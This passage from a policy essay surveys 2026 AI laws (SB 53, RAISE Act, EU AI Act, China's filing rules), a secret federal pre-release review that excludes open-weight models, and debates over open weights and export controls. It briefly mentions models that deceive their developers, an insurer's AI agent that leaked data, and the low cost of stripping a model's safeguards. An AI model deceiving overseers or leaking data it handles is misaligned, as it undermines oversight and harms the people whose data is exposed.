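Outsiders would also see much less than they do on the web. Businesses could search a public list of registered models, but most other information would be confidential, both to protect trade secrets and because some of it could help people build dangerous models. The public would therefore depend on government staff to find false entries. McKernon and colleagues want governments to do this work rather than outsource it. They cite the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's certification of its own aircraft as warnings.

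### What existing laws require

Several governments now regulate developers of advanced models, though none of the laws below fully implements the registry proposal. California, New York and Illinois focus on the largest developers. The European Union (EU) regulates models and particular uses of AI, and China regulates services offered to the public.

| Law | Who has duties | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
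| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that use over 10^26 operations to train a model, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Registration, a published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
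| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, taking effect in stages | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations, and providers of high-risk systems | Notification, testing and incident reports for the largest models; registration of high-risk systems |
| China's filing rules, first announced in 2021 | Providers of public services that generate content or could influence public opinion | The provider's name, the service's field of use and a self-assessment, within 10 days |

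New York has opened its registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The register lists developers, so a hospital could not use it to find out which model it was running. China's register lists services. McKernon and colleagues say its main purpose is to manage the influence of generated content on public opinion. They describe the EU's register of high-risk systems as mainly a contact directory.

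The EU AI Act contains a limited version of the rule that customers must check. It applies only to public authorities, and only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those in education, policing and migration. If an authority finds that a high-risk system it plans to use is missing from the EU's database, it must not use it. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

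These laws give open-weight models no blanket exemption. Under SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so a developer that publishes the weights of a covered model must also publish the required report. The EU excuses open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. China's rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in China, so a company that only publishes weights has nothing to file under them. The duty falls instead on any company that builds a public chatbot on those weights, and that company can still switch the model off.

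Most makers of derivative models fall outside the American and European rules, because the thresholds depend on computing power. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token. Training an existing model with 70 billion parameters on another billion tokens therefore takes about

6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations.

California's threshold is about 240,000 times higher, and SB 53 counts only the computing power that the developer itself uses. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only after using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original developer had trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would need to train it on about five trillion more. Compressing or merging models takes far less computing power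 than training, and removing a model's safeguards can also take little.

Lawmakers reasonably exempted small developers, since a student shouldn't have to write a safety framework before fine-tuning a model. But the exemption leaves a gap between the original developer, who has reported everything, and the person using a derivative that the developer has never heard of. Criminal law still covers what that person does. For instance, the federal order described below directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

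### Incident reports and audits

SB 53 would probably not require anyone to report the insurer's leaking agent. The law requires reports of critical safety incidents, which it defines mostly as deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. It also requires these reports only from frontier developers, and neither the anonymous user nor the software firm is one. Privacy law would probably require the insurer to disclose the leak, but the disclosure might not name the model, so other companies using the same compressed file might learn nothing from it.

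Incident reports that AI developers send to California are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state publishes only anonymised summaries. The web's root programs make CAs report incidents in public, so outsiders could follow Google's case against Entrust. California's officials could build a similar record of a careless AI developer, but customers and rival developers could not see it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a weapon would be dangerous to publish, but secrecy is harder to justify for a report whose only problem is that it arrived late.

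Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The federal government is moving faster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will have the same conflict of interest as auditors of certificate authorities.

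The state laws also rely on fines, which don't stop any copy of a model from working. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which its strictest duties begin, so a developer might find the publicity worse than the fine.

### A federal review that left out open weights

An open-weight model is easiest to control just before its developer releases it. In 2026 the United States created a pre-release review, then reportedly excluded open-weight models from it.

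President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. The order directed officials to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The section on this arrangement expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing a model.

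Officials showed the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risks. It reportedly also says that it should not be read as restricting open models after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes this exemption as covering models made by American companies. The framework was never likely to cover Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that companies volunteer to stay in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

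The exemption covers the models for which an early review matters most, because a discovery made the day after their release comes too late.

Officials also seem to have had doubts. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that at the August meeting they said they were considering an extension to open-weight models. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) cited a WIRED report that such models could join the review once they reached the frontier. Outsiders could not easily tell what came of this because the framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models it covers among the unknowns.

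Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order rules out a mandatory one. Congress may now create a mandatory system. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills under discussion in December 2026, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If such a requirement covered open weights, it could block an American model before its weights were released, but it would not affect foreign models or copies already in circulation.

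### The dispute over open weights

The political argument centres on that limitation. Strong open-weight models already come mostly from China, so an American ban would remove the American ones and leave the others. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2 December 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to protect access to these models, citing lower costs among their benefits.

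In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that open-weight models pose special safety problems, but argues that the United States should respond by paying for safer open models. The government would promise a fixed sum, payable only on delivery, to any American developer whose model met set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. Federal agencies would also give preference to secure American open models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves.

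This would help companies that want a reliable model, but a criminal could keep using the most dangerous one available. To address this, Hedlin suggests that American researchers could find ways to remove dangerous abilities from a model and build safeguards that users can't easily strip out, then share these methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. If the methods worked and Chinese developers adopted them, both of which are uncertain, later open models would be safer everywhere. Hedlin also expects that China would take American proposals for joint rules more seriously if American companies had strong open models of their own to restrict.

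The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a bargain that would cost the government less. The leading American developers want legal protection from antitrust law, known as a safe harbour, so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Under the proposal, a developer that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbour would not cover liability for harm done with the weights.

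The evaluation would come before release, when it can still make a difference. But only developers that wanted the antitrust protection would have to accept it, and an evaluator could easily miss an ability that someone later brings out with better tools or further training. The schedule might also pressure evaluators to approve a model on time.

Others would rather control what developers and operators need. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the American and Chinese governments both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Possible chokepoints include chips, rented computing power and access to hosted models. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how American controls have already spread from chips and chip-making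 equipment to remote cloud services and, in 2026, to models.

The record so far is poor. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule did not cover open-weight models. The department began to withdraw it that May, before it had much effect, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. It was the first to treat a frontier model itself as a controlled item, according to *Open or Closed*, from the National Committee on US-China Relations.

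Controls on chips have lasted longer, but developers can get around them. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable model and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. If he was right, Moonshot got past controls on both chips and hosted models.

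An article on the legal site Lawfare calls the export controls on chips "a cautionary tale" and suggests that they may have sped up China's progress. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. It is hard to establish that the controls helped China, because Chinese developers might have advanced even faster with unlimited chips. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) makes the more modest claim that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. The controls could still be worth having if they gave defenders a few more months to repair software.

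### Who watches the gatekeeper

Any gatekeeper strong enough to block a dangerous model could also block a competitor's model. The secret federal framework has already raised this concern. The public and much of the industry do not know its thresholds or its list of trusted partners, who get the most powerful models early, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies not invited to the August meeting did not know what was in the framework. A trusted partner could use its early access to fix its software, but also to build products before smaller rivals see the model.

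Governments can also abuse the power or use it clumsily. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument about the order against Anthropic's two models. He says the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal standard for when to use it. A hospital that depended on one of those models could not have predicted the shutdown from any published rule.

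The revenue thresholds in the state laws offer some protection against entrenchment because they spare small companies most of the paperwork. Requiring every developer to have a licence would help entrench large companies, which can pay for lawyers and endure a long wait more easily than new ones can.

Mozilla's report on open-source AI, which argues for open models, notes that Mozilla exists because one company tried to control access to the web. Mozilla is now one of the web's gatekeepers itself, but it decides a narrow question under public rules. The federal review decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, which is a much broader question, and its rules are secret.
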